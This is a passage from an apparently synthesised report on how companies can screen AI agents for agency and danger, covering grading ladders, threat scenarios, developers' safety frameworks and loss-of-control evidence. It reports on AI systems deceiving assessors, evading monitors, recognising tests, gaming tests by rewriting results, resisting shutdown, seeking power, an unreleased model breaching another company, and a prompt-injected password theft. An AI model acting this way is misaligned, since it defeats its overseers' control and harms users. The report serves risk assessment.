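If the copy that lost points on the sales report tries the red folder less often, its choice depends on what the report is now worth. If both copies try the red folder equally often despite passing the check, their choice looks habitual.

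Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend using identical copies of an agent as controls. The copies differ only in their history, so the history must have caused any difference in behaviour. This makes them better controls than any rat could be. Schulz and Scheuber also recommend repeated runs, since a language model picks its words partly at random. The testers must decide where the agent will keep its experience. A new conversation removes anything that was only in the agent's context, the text it can currently read, so the record of lost points has to stay in the context or enter the model's weights through training.

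Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on many accounts of people avoiding what has hurt them, so it might stop opening the red folder because such stories usually continue that way. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation. For states that come from training, they propose testing a "told copy" of the model, which reads about the training in its context but does not undergo it. If the told copy behaves the same way as the trained model, reading the description was enough to produce the effect.

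An agent may avoid a bad outcome by continuing a familiar story from its training text. This matters less to a screener than to a psychiatrist who wants to know whether a machine shares a process with patients, because the agent has still avoided the outcome. How the agent avoided it matters when the company wants to predict what the agent will do in settings that its training text does not describe. A test with arbitrary folder names and unfamiliar rewards would be more informative.

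Passing the devaluation test also does not prove that an agent plans with a model of the world. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an agent with a successor representation could pass. Such an agent stores a forecast of the situations that usually follow from its present one, and combines it with the current value of those situations. When a value changes, its choice changes immediately. But the forecast comes from past experience, so the agent is slow to notice when an action starts to lead somewhere else.

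The testers could therefore add a second experiment that changes the route. They would first make the sales report worth more than the stock report, then place the agent inside each folder and let it see that the two reports have changed places. At that point, the agent would not have used either command since the change. The table gives the expected result for three pure types of agent.

| How the agent chooses | The sales report loses its value | The reports change places |
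|---|---|---|
| Stored values of actions | Keeps trying the red folder | Keeps trying the red folder |
| Stored forecasts of what follows | Tries it less | Keeps trying the red folder |
| Search over a model of the world | Tries it less | Tries it less |

A simpler check tests whether an agent's actions depend on the information that should determine them. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) reports that removing or scrambling the decisive information in experiments made the agents' final actions fail. The paper recommends measuring this dependence because neither a plausible explanation nor a high score establishes it. The check would show that the coding agent uses the error message it received, but not whether the agent represents a goal.

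### Agency as adaptation

Devaluing a reward and changing a route are both interventions, meaning deliberate changes an experimenter makes to see what else changes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, define goal-directed agency by how an agent responds to interventions. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn because watering makes the grass green. If someone replaced the lawn with grass that needs less water, he would probably water less, whereas a sprinkler on a timer would keep watering the same amount.

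They represent this with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, such as from the sprinkler to the greenness of the grass. They then add a node for the mechanism behind each variable: Mr Jones's watering policy and the way the grass responds to water. Changing how the grass responds changes his policy, so an arrow runs from the grass mechanism to the policy. They look for this influence of consequences on behaviour in an agent. They do not count changes the agent has no chance to adapt to, such as a change in the grass after Mr Jones has fixed his policy.

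Adaptation has four measurable aspects. Speed is how quickly the agent adjusts, and effectiveness is how well it performs after the change compared with before. Robustness is the range of changes in its environment that it can handle, and retargetability is the range of changes in its goal. Swapping the reports tests robustness, and penalizing one report tests retargetability. Speed matters because a habitual agent will also adjust if its developers keep training it. MacDermott and colleagues compare a person who puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations.

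MacDermott and colleagues add four other dimensions: the number of options open to the agent, its influence, its coherence and its tendency to preserve itself. Their account is close to grading visible behaviour, since it requires only that a system act as if it had preferences about the world. But they also announce a result that an agent needs an internal causal model to adapt. Assessors could use such a result to infer something about the mechanism from well-chosen interventions, without examining the agent's internals.

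### Scale, coherence and the pursuit of power

The AI researcher Richard Ngo is more specific about what should happen inside a goal-directed system. He thinks that definitions based on behaviour say too little, because almost any behaviour can count as maximising some quantity. Instead he lists six factors, each a matter of degree:

- *Self-awareness* is understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
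- *Planning* is considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism* is choosing between plans by the value of the outcomes they produce.
- *Scale* is sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence* is being internally united behind the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility* is adapting plans as circumstances change instead of continuing the same pattern.

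Ngo worries that an AI system might pursue power as a means to other ends. Money, information and continued operation are useful for many goals, but mostly for large ones, so he regards scale as crucial. A coding agent that plans very well but considers only the file it is editing has little use for power over the company. The factors can also vary separately. A question-answering system might lack planning or consequentialism, while a GPS navigator has a little consequentialism because it reroutes drivers around congestion.

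A system with high grades on all six factors could pursue power, but whether it does also depends on its goals. Ngo notes that a highly agentic system whose goal is to remain subordinate to people might never seek influence. He disagrees somewhat with Chan and colleagues, who warn that agency may emerge from general improvements in a model. Ngo expects agency to require selection during training, though he also expects commercial pressure to favour such training.

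In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a further reason for including coherence. He notes that accounts based on behaviour automatically require some coherence, because an observer could not infer a goal from a system that kept undoing what it had done. Accounts based on internal representations don't automatically require it, because a system could represent several goals and calculate well about each while its actions kept working against one another.

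In *Representation and Agency*, Shea illustrates the point with a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends. The guest has to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way, or each action will undo the result of the last. The coding agent has a similar problem if it is told to make the login page both fast and secure. It might remove a security check to speed up the page, restore it an hour later, and then remove it again. Shea argues that the danger of such conflict grows as the mechanisms for pursuing goals become more complex, so the mechanisms that keep goals consistent should be graded as a separate dimension.

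High coherence could make an agent more reliable, but it could also make an unwanted goal more dangerous, because the agent would be better able to pursue that goal for weeks. Assessors should therefore record coherence separately and not treat it as a safeguard. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring it by comparing the goals that an agent appears to pursue across different decisions.

### Three graded ladders

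These accounts provide enough material for short scales of goal representation, planning and behavioural flexibility. In the table, "literature" marks a step that a source describes, "synthesis" marks one that fills a gap between described steps, and "mixed" marks one that combines the two. Arranging the steps on scales from 0 to 3 is itself a synthesis, and nobody has tested whether assessors would agree on the grades.

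| Ability | Grade | What the agent does | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal representation | 0: none | Does not keep seeking any particular state | Literature |
| Goal representation | 1: implicit | Keeps reaching an outcome by using stored values of actions | Literature |
| Goal representation | 2: explicit | Represents the value of the outcome and uses it to choose actions | Literature |
| Goal representation | 3: revisable | Can also examine its goals and change or drop them for a reason | Synthesis |
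| Planning | 0: reactive | Responds to the present input without regard to later effects | Synthesis |
| Planning | 1: instrumental | Has learned to value some outcomes as steps towards others | Literature |
| Planning | 2: search | Compares sequences of actions in a model of the world | Mixed |
| Planning | 3: long and hierarchical | Divides a long plan into smaller plans and keeps them consistent | Mixed |
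| Behavioural flexibility | 0: fixed routine | Repeats the same actions after they have failed | Literature |
| Behavioural flexibility | 1: known alternatives | Switches to another routine it has already learned | Synthesis |
| Behavioural flexibility | 2: adapted plan | Changes its plan when circumstances change | Literature |
| Behavioural flexibility | 3: new means | Finds means it has never used, in a setting it has never met | Synthesis |

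The first three steps for goal representation follow Dung, who contrasts a pocket calculator with systems under habitual and goal-directed control. The step from learned instrumental value to long, coherent plans also comes from Dung. He treats calculation over a model of the world as part of goal-directedness, so placing it on the planning ladder is this report's synthesis, as is requiring long plans to have a hierarchy. Steps 0 and 2 of the third ladder come from Ngo's description of flexibility, and a test for step 3 could be based on MacDermott and colleagues' robustness measure.

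Version A of the coding agent would get 1 for goal representation, probably 1 for planning, and 0 for flexibility because of how it behaved on the new machine. Version B would get at least 2 for both goal representation and flexibility, and its flexibility grade would be 3 if it rewrote the results file without having done anything similar before. Its planning grade would depend on whether it compared several options in advance or tried them one after another.

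The ladders for goal representation and planning overlap, since an agent can't choose actions by the value of an outcome unless it knows something about which actions lead to it. An agent can still score differently on the two. For example, an agent with a successor representation would get 2 for goal representation, because its choices respond to current values, but only 1 for planning, because it does not search.

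"Revisable" needs the most care. It could mean that people can give the agent a new goal, which makes the agent easier to correct, or that the agent can change its own goals, which may make it harder to control. The ladder uses the second sense because it resembles the ability to reflect on reasons, which Dung places under intentionality. An assessor should record separately whether people can redirect the agent.

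Another possible ladder, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, ranks agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. MacDermott and colleagues, who cite Dennett, think language models probably belong on the highest level because they can learn from a prompt and from human text. Most of a company's agents would then share the top grade, so the ladder would be of little use for choosing among them.

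### A proposal to limit agency from inside

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, by Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph, goes beyond grading and proposes adjusting an agent's agency directly. It describes agency along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, even when a task does not call for them. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it changes its strategy to keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles.

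For each dimension, developers would train one probe to read the model's internal activity and another to find a direction in which to shift that activity. An operator would then set a target on a slider from −1 to 1. While the agent works, the system would add a multiple of the direction to the activity in selected layers of the network, and adjust the multiple until the reading reached the target:

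new activity = old activity + strength × direction

Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, so that it works reliably without acting independently. They compare their proposed overall limit on agency to emission standards and limits on nuclear material.

The sliders build on work by Yida Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and alter a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph hypothesize that probes could also measure and control rigidity, independence and persistence, but they report no experiment on these and acknowledge that the approach still needs testing across fields and types of agent. They also give no number for any ceiling and no rule for combining the three readings into one "agency level". Even if the probes worked, adjusting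 an agent could move a reading to its target without changing what the agent does.

### Whether assessors can read inner goals

Critics can object that nobody can yet dependably obtain the information this approach needs, and the work of Arghal and colleagues largely supports them. The best probe in that work identified the contents of about 70% of the grid squares, and placed the goal less than two steps from its true position on average, even on the largest grids. A similar tool predicted the agent's next move correctly 66% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. For the next five moves together, the success rate was at best about 7%, well above chance but far too low for an assessor who wants to know what an agent is planning.

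Being able to read information from an agent's internal activity also doesn't show that the agent uses it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in one layer at a time, the agent's choices did not change. They changed only when the researchers intervened in all layers at once, and then only at certain points in the text. The experiments were preliminary and concerned positions on a grid, so they do not refute the idea of agency sliders, but they are a reason not to assume that changing a readable feature will change what the agent does. The task was also easier than a real assessment because the researchers had set the goal and could check the probe against it. An assessor looking for an unwanted goal would not know the correct answer in advance.

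These results are a strong argument against using probes to enforce a legal ceiling at present, because a developer could pass or fail on a reading with no established connection to behaviour. They are a weaker argument against grading mechanisms in general. Adams and Dickinson learned something about how rats choose by changing one thing at a time and observing the effect, without measuring brain activity. A screener can do the same with an agent, even if its supplier won't give access to the model's internals. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests based on interventions, to distinguish systems that store goal information from those that only appear to have goals.

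An agent may still deceive an assessor during intervention tests, though better probes may eventually help detect this. Until then, an assessor can base the grade on interventions and use readings of internal activity as supporting evidence. If no one has run a suitable test, the profile should say "unknown" rather than 0, because a 0 would mean that the agent has no goals.

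## Starting from threat scenarios

An assessor who can't tell how the coding agent chooses its actions can still start from a threat scenario and test only the abilities that the scenario's steps require. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build their safety frameworks around such scenarios. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

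### Why begin with the harm

A full assessment has to end in a judgement about harm, and a planning grade is not enough to reach one, because an agent that schedules deliveries could have the same grade as one that can organise an attack on a power station. Starting from a scenario gives every test a purpose, because the assessor knows beforehand which harm would be harder to rule out if the agent did well. Scenarios also give outside experts specific assumptions to dispute. A hospital's head of computer security may have no view on whether planning at level 4 is dangerous, but she can point out that one step in a scenario is much easier than the assessor supposed.

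Starting from scenarios can also help identify dangerous systems that have little agency. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its first biological and chemical threshold at a model that meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training create known threats. A chatbot could do this by answering questions, without starting anything itself or planning beyond its next reply. It would get a low grade for autonomy, so a company that screened by agency alone might well clear it without a full risk assessment.

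### From a hospital attack to a set of tests

Suppose the company fears that criminals will use its coding agent to shut down the computers at hundreds of hospitals at once, and that patients will die as a result. The table works backwards from that harm. A real assessment would describe each step in much more detail.

| Step | Ability the step requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness in the hospitals' software | Discovering unknown flaws | Search a realistic program in which the testers know of flaws |
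| Break in | Turning a flaw into a working attack | Attack an isolated test server |
| Reach the machines that matter | Planning, and changing the plan when a route closes | Cross a simulated hospital network that the testers alter halfway |
| Stay unnoticed | Concealing activity | Repeat the previous test with normal monitoring switched on |
| Repeat this at hundreds of hospitals | Working for days without human help | Count how many simulated hospitals the agent reaches alone |

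The assessor can run the cheapest test of a necessary ability first. If an agent can't break into an easy server even with good tools and instructions, it can't carry out this attack alone, and the company can skip the expensive simulations. The document summariser would fail this test. But a failure is evidence of inability only if the testers have tried hard to get the agent's best performance. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

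The criminals may also have some of the abilities themselves. If they already know how to break into one hospital but lack the staff to attack hundreds, they need the agent only for scale, and only the last test matters much. An agent that fails the first test could still make the attack possible, so the assessor should compare what the group could achieve with and without the agent.

A little arithmetic shows where to look most closely. Suppose an agent's chances of completing the five steps, each given success at the step before, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The chance of completing the whole attack by this route is their product:

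0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.018, or about 2%

If an update raises the first figure from 0.9 to 1, the product rises only to 2%, whereas raising the last from 0.1 to 0.5 brings it to 9%. The assessor should watch the weakest step, since a modest improvement there can make the attack feasible. The figures are invented, and nobody can estimate such chances precisely. They also cover only one route to the harm, so even if the product is low, the harm may still be likely through other routes.

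Some dimensions of a profile belong in this assessment because they matter at particular steps of the scenario. Planning and behavioural flexibility matter at the third step, and autonomy matters at the fifth. Goal representation barely matters, because the criminals provide the goal. It would matter in a scenario where nobody requests an attack and the agent disables the company's monitoring because it obstructs the agent's task. The assessor would then also need to know the agent's propensity to do such things.

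The trading agent would pass every test in the hospital scenario and could still ruin the company. It needs its own scenario, perhaps one in which a false news report sets off a long series of bad trades. A company with many kinds of agent will have to write many scenarios, and this extra work is one drawback of the approach.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

OpenAI gives the most explicit rules for choosing capabilities. A "Tracked Category" is an area of capability that the company measures at every release its framework covers. OpenAI requires five things of it:

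- *Plausible:* someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- *Measurable:* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe:* the scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new:* nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of 2021.
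- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

The hospital attack would probably meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. It meets the fourth because of its scale, since criminals could already attack single hospitals before 2021. The trading agent's losses would not be severe enough unless they spread through the financial system. The company would therefore need a lower threshold than OpenAI's to protect itself from its own agents.

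OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that limits attackers, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

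Planning and autonomy play a smaller part. OpenAI's first framework, a 2023 beta, included "model autonomy" among its four tracked risks and graded each from low to critical. The 2025 version split this risk into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet track in the same way. OpenAI did not consider the threat scenarios for these two mature enough.

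OpenAI defines long-range autonomy in terms of a threat scenario. A model has it if it can carry out a long enough series of actions to complete a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. If the model also has a High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. An agent with top grades for planning and autonomy, but no dangerous capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI research, would therefore not require this report.

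This rule suits a developer with limited money, since long plans are harmless in many agents. But it could miss a dangerous agent in the hospital scenario, where a criminal group with its own experts might need the agent mostly for its endurance. The agent could make the attack possible even if it fell short of High on a test of technical skill. OpenAI's High threshold mentions removing bottlenecks to scale, so OpenAI's assessors could still catch such an agent if they tested for endurance.

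OpenAI usually starts an assessment when it plans a release. Covered releases include new frontier models (the company's most advanced) and agentic systems that substantially extend the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. A major change to an existing model's deployment can also count. The automated tests and the experts' deep dives then follow.

The company's Astra model went through this sequence in 2026. In August, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out a Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued testing. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. OpenAI took precautions before it had proof, and a screener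 could use the same standard by ordering a full assessment when a quick test fails to rule out the danger.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Its stated reason, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, is that models were approaching or crossing thresholds largely written in 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the accompanying monitoring at about 20%. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include a system card and a new tool for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework.

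### Anthropic's change from capability jumps to regular reports

Anthropic once had a more mechanical rule. Its October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment of a new model if the model's "effective compute" was at least four times that of the last model assessed, or if six months' worth of further training and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods, so better methods raise it even if computing power stays the same. The interval was originally three months, but after one round of evaluations finished three days late, Anthropic extended it to six to avoid rushed work.

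The rule was easy to apply as a screen because staff could check much of it against training records before running any tests. It was also crude, because a fourfold rise suggests that something has changed but doesn't show whether the model has become better at writing poetry or at breaking into servers. The later assessment had to determine that. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release the model if its capabilities were still far enough from the danger thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place.

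The 2024 policy also contained something close to a graded trigger. Anthropic had previously treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards. It decided that the level of ability it first considered did not justify them, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up its preparations. The policy thus separated the ability that prompts further evaluation from the ability that requires stronger safeguards, much as screening differs from a full assessment.

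By early 2026, the capability thresholds were becoming hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This made general capability the trigger for a report, so Anthropic did not first have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

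Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the old rule with a schedule under which Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly available models and internal models that could pose significant additional risks, including any that carry out large-scale research fully autonomously. A new release doesn't require a new report, but if Anthropic judges that the released model is significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. It must do the same within 30 days if an internal model comes within the report's scope.

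Each Risk Report must address four dangers. The first two are that AI helps people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, or new and far more destructive ones. The third is that AI speeds up research so much that it threatens international security. The fourth is sabotage by the AI system itself, and its threshold resembles a profile. A system meets it only if people rely on it heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed work and for subterfuge. Reliance and access concern the system's place in an organisation more than its capabilities.

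Reports at fixed intervals keep a series of small improvements from going unnoticed, which can happen when each new model counts as only slightly better than the last. They also leave more to judgement. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that flexibility is the policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic itself decides whether a new model is "significantly more capable", and the policy contains no ratio that an outsider could check.

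Anthropic revised the policy three times by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold for AI research concerns a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, more power over external review. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and refined the rules for updates between reports.

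*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing in which Anthropic determined in November that it had met the research threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. A forecast can therefore act as a trigger, which allows time to prepare, but outsiders can test a forecast less easily than a model.

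The company's chief executive wants the law to require assessments even earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Under such a law, no one would screen frontier models to decide whether they needed an assessment, but screening would still be useful for the much larger number of agents that other companies build with those models.

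### Google DeepMind's levels for instrumental reasoning

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also works backwards from severe harms. The company identifies "critical capability levels", at which a model without further safeguards may pose a heightened risk of such harm. The September 2025 version covers misuse in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful manipulation, as well as AI research and misalignment.

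For misalignment, DeepMind describes two levels of instrumental reasoning, which means reasoning about the intermediate steps to a goal. At the first level, a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that, without added safeguards, DeepMind can't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. One possible safeguard is a program that automatically reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, DeepMind can't rule out the danger even with such a program in place.

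These levels come closer to grading a model's inner workings than anything in OpenAI's tracked categories. But DeepMind defines them by what a model could do despite a particular safeguard, not by how it represents its goals. Version B of the coding agent, which works out how to get passing tests, could be a good instrumental reasoner in the ordinary sense and still be below the first level if it couldn't hide what it was doing.

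DeepMind uses early warning evaluations to decide when to examine a model more closely. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, set to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the threshold, the company analyses the risk and prepares a response. A model that improves quickly needs either a lower alert threshold or more frequent testing.

### The European code's two stages

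The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI distinguishes light and full assessments more clearly than the companies' frameworks do. Providers define trigger points and run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at each one. A trigger point may be a date, a stage of development or an amount of training compute. It may also be a change in who can use the model, in its inference compute or in its affordances.

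If the light evaluations cause concern, the provider must investigate more broadly or deeply, or begin a full systemic risk assessment. Reports of serious incidents and monitoring after release can also trigger these steps. In the full process, the provider identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable, and reduces it if it isn't. The provider must do this at least once before it puts the model on the market, and again if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example because new tools have materially changed what the model can do.

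The code names four risks that every full assessment must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also lists possible sources of risk in three groups:

- *Capabilities* include working autonomously, planning over long periods, learning new tasks, evading human oversight, self-replication, automating AI research and using tools.
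- *Propensities* include misalignment with human intentions, lawlessness, seeking power, resisting changes to goals and colluding with other AI systems.
- *Affordances* include access to tools, computing power and physical systems, the level of human oversight, and the way the provider distributes the model.

These lists are the closest thing in the code to a profile, although they have no grades. They include several dimensions of agency, such as autonomy and long-range planning, but providers use them to identify and analyse risks, not to calculate a score. A provider could therefore start with a profile of its model, notice a combination such as long-range planning and access to critical infrastructure, and write a scenario about it.

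The code has already widened what OpenAI covers. OpenAI said that its 2025 revision of its own framework moved persuasion to other policies. OpenAI (2026) then published a separate framework for European and Californian rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company still uses the earlier framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

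### Capabilities behind a loss of control

Loss of control is the hardest of the four European risks to turn into a list of steps, because nobody has a full example of it to study. The *International AI Safety Report* approaches it through the abilities an AI system would need. A table in the first edition, from January 2025, named nine capabilities that could, in some combinations, allow a system to undermine human control:

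- acting as an agent, with plans, tools and long-term goals
- deception
- scheming, or finding ways to reach goals by evading oversight
- theory of mind, or predicting what people believe and want
- situational awareness, or using information about itself and its surroundings
- persuasion
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- AI development
- offensive cyber abilities

Agency as a whole is one of the nine items here. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about which combination would be enough. This disagreement is understandable, because what a system needs depends on the route it takes. A system that copies itself to outside computers needs cyber skills, while one that persuades its operators not to switch it off may not.

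*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examines how good the evidence for such abilities is, reviewing 19 studies of eight properties. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered its full scope and applied outside the laboratory. A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence speculative, and mostly cautious ratings made it weak. They then combined the studies of each property into a single judgement.

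| Property | Judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, including several independent demonstrations |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people measure success) | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree, though the behaviour was uncommon |
| Agency; persuasion; self-preservation; goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrongly learned goal in new settings) | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
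| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies that point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Two positive studies, outweighed by a stronger negative one |

Overall, Uuk and colleagues consider loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that the phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No study did well on whether its results apply outside the laboratory. They add that researchers may never be able to responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. An assessor who waits for strong evidence that an agent can escape and copy itself might therefore not get it until the agent has done so.

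The judgement on situational awareness needs particular care because the review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and the tests of self-knowledge can't distinguish real awareness from memorised facts. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model could do this by recognising the typical wording of a test, without knowing much about itself, so the two findings are compatible. For a screener, the ability to recognise tests matters more than self-knowledge, because an agent that has it can behave well until the test is over.

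Uuk and colleagues define agency by autonomy, goal complexity and generality, three of the four dimensions in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles. But they judge each property separately and do not model how the properties interact, so their review can't settle which combination of abilities is dangerous. The review can still help a company choose tests, and Uuk and colleagues recommend tests of deceptive behaviour over questions about a model's self-knowledge.

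### Harms that nobody imagined

Starting from scenarios limits assessors to harms they have thought of, and few would have listed a "hit piece" like the one about Scott Shambaugh. OpenAI's second criterion requires a capability to be measurable before the company tracks it, so a real but hard-to-test danger may get less attention than one with a convenient benchmark. The Research Categories reduce this problem, since OpenAI uses them partly for risks it can't yet measure rigorously.

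Developers know that their threat scenarios may be incomplete. OpenAI says its beta framework included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a separate argument that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Its analysis of misalignment acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that relevant capabilities may change suddenly as models grow. Either could open a route that the scenarios leave out.

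Companies can supplement scenarios with open-ended testing, in which testers explore a system without a fixed list of dangers. The European code requires some such testing to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities. The company could give two testers a week with the coding agent on a realistic copy of its systems. If they saw the agent post public complaints whenever someone rejected its work, they could write a harassment scenario and test how often the harassment happened and how severe it became.

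Open-ended testing has no clear stopping point, and a week without surprises proves little, especially if the agent can tell that it is being tested. It is also too slow to use on every agent, but a profile could help decide which agents receive it. If an agent has high grades for autonomy and behavioural flexibility, and no existing scenario covers what it can do with its tools, the screener has a reason to run open-ended tests even if every scenario-based test found no problems.

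A developer can foresee a threat scenario and still assess the model too late. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had described a similar scenario more than a year earlier, warning that a model with strong cyber abilities and long-range autonomy might bypass safeguards such as sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running programs. But its framework concentrated on assessments before release, and the model did the damage without being released. The company with the coding agent should therefore screen it before the first test on a machine connected to the internet, not just before the first customer uses it.

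## Starting from what the agent is allowed to do

A company usually knows more about an agent's permissions than about its abilities, because it granted the permissions itself. Screening could therefore begin with the tools an agent can use, where it works and how closely a person supervises it. This check takes little effort, and managers can act on the result at once. For example, they can have the agent disconnected from the network, which is much faster than reducing the model's planning ability.

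### One model in two deployments

Suppose the document summariser and the coding agent run on the same language model, and both read a file in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send out passwords. The summariser holds no passwords and can only return text to the employee who uploaded the file. The coding agent has a terminal, a network connection and the password to the customer database. A test of the model alone would give both agents the same grade, even though the coding agent would cause a data breach if the model followed the instruction, while the summariser would only produce a strange summary.

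*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two military uses of AI. One system scans and transliterates archive documents, and the other helps select targets. Both work in the same environment, but the playbook counts only the second as a high-stakes deployment. A malfunction in such a deployment would probably have severe effects, and the setting is so complex and leaves so little time to respond that one failure can set off others. The playbook names the military, critical infrastructure and AI research as environments that deserve caution.

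Grading models would also do little to distinguish products on the market. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. On the index's website, they conclude that evaluations of agents depend on tools and level of autonomy, "making model-level evaluation insufficient". Testing the models is still worthwhile, and is easier because there are few of them, but it can't show which of two products built on the same model needs a full assessment.

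Supervision can also change between design and use. On several business platforms that Staufer and colleagues examined, the customer directs each step while building an agent, but the finished agent runs by itself whenever an email arrives or a database changes. The platform's maker can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model, but the screening falls to the customer because only they know where the agent will work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also concludes that evaluation must be based on the actual deployment and not a general description of the model. An ability that helps catch errors in one deployment could support harmful use in another.

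### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al.) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user may be a person or another AI agent. Each of the paper's five levels corresponds to a role for the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Control the whole task |
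| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, which asks for advice and preferences | Give feedback, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent, which asks only when it can't proceed or needs consent | Approve or reject actions and supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

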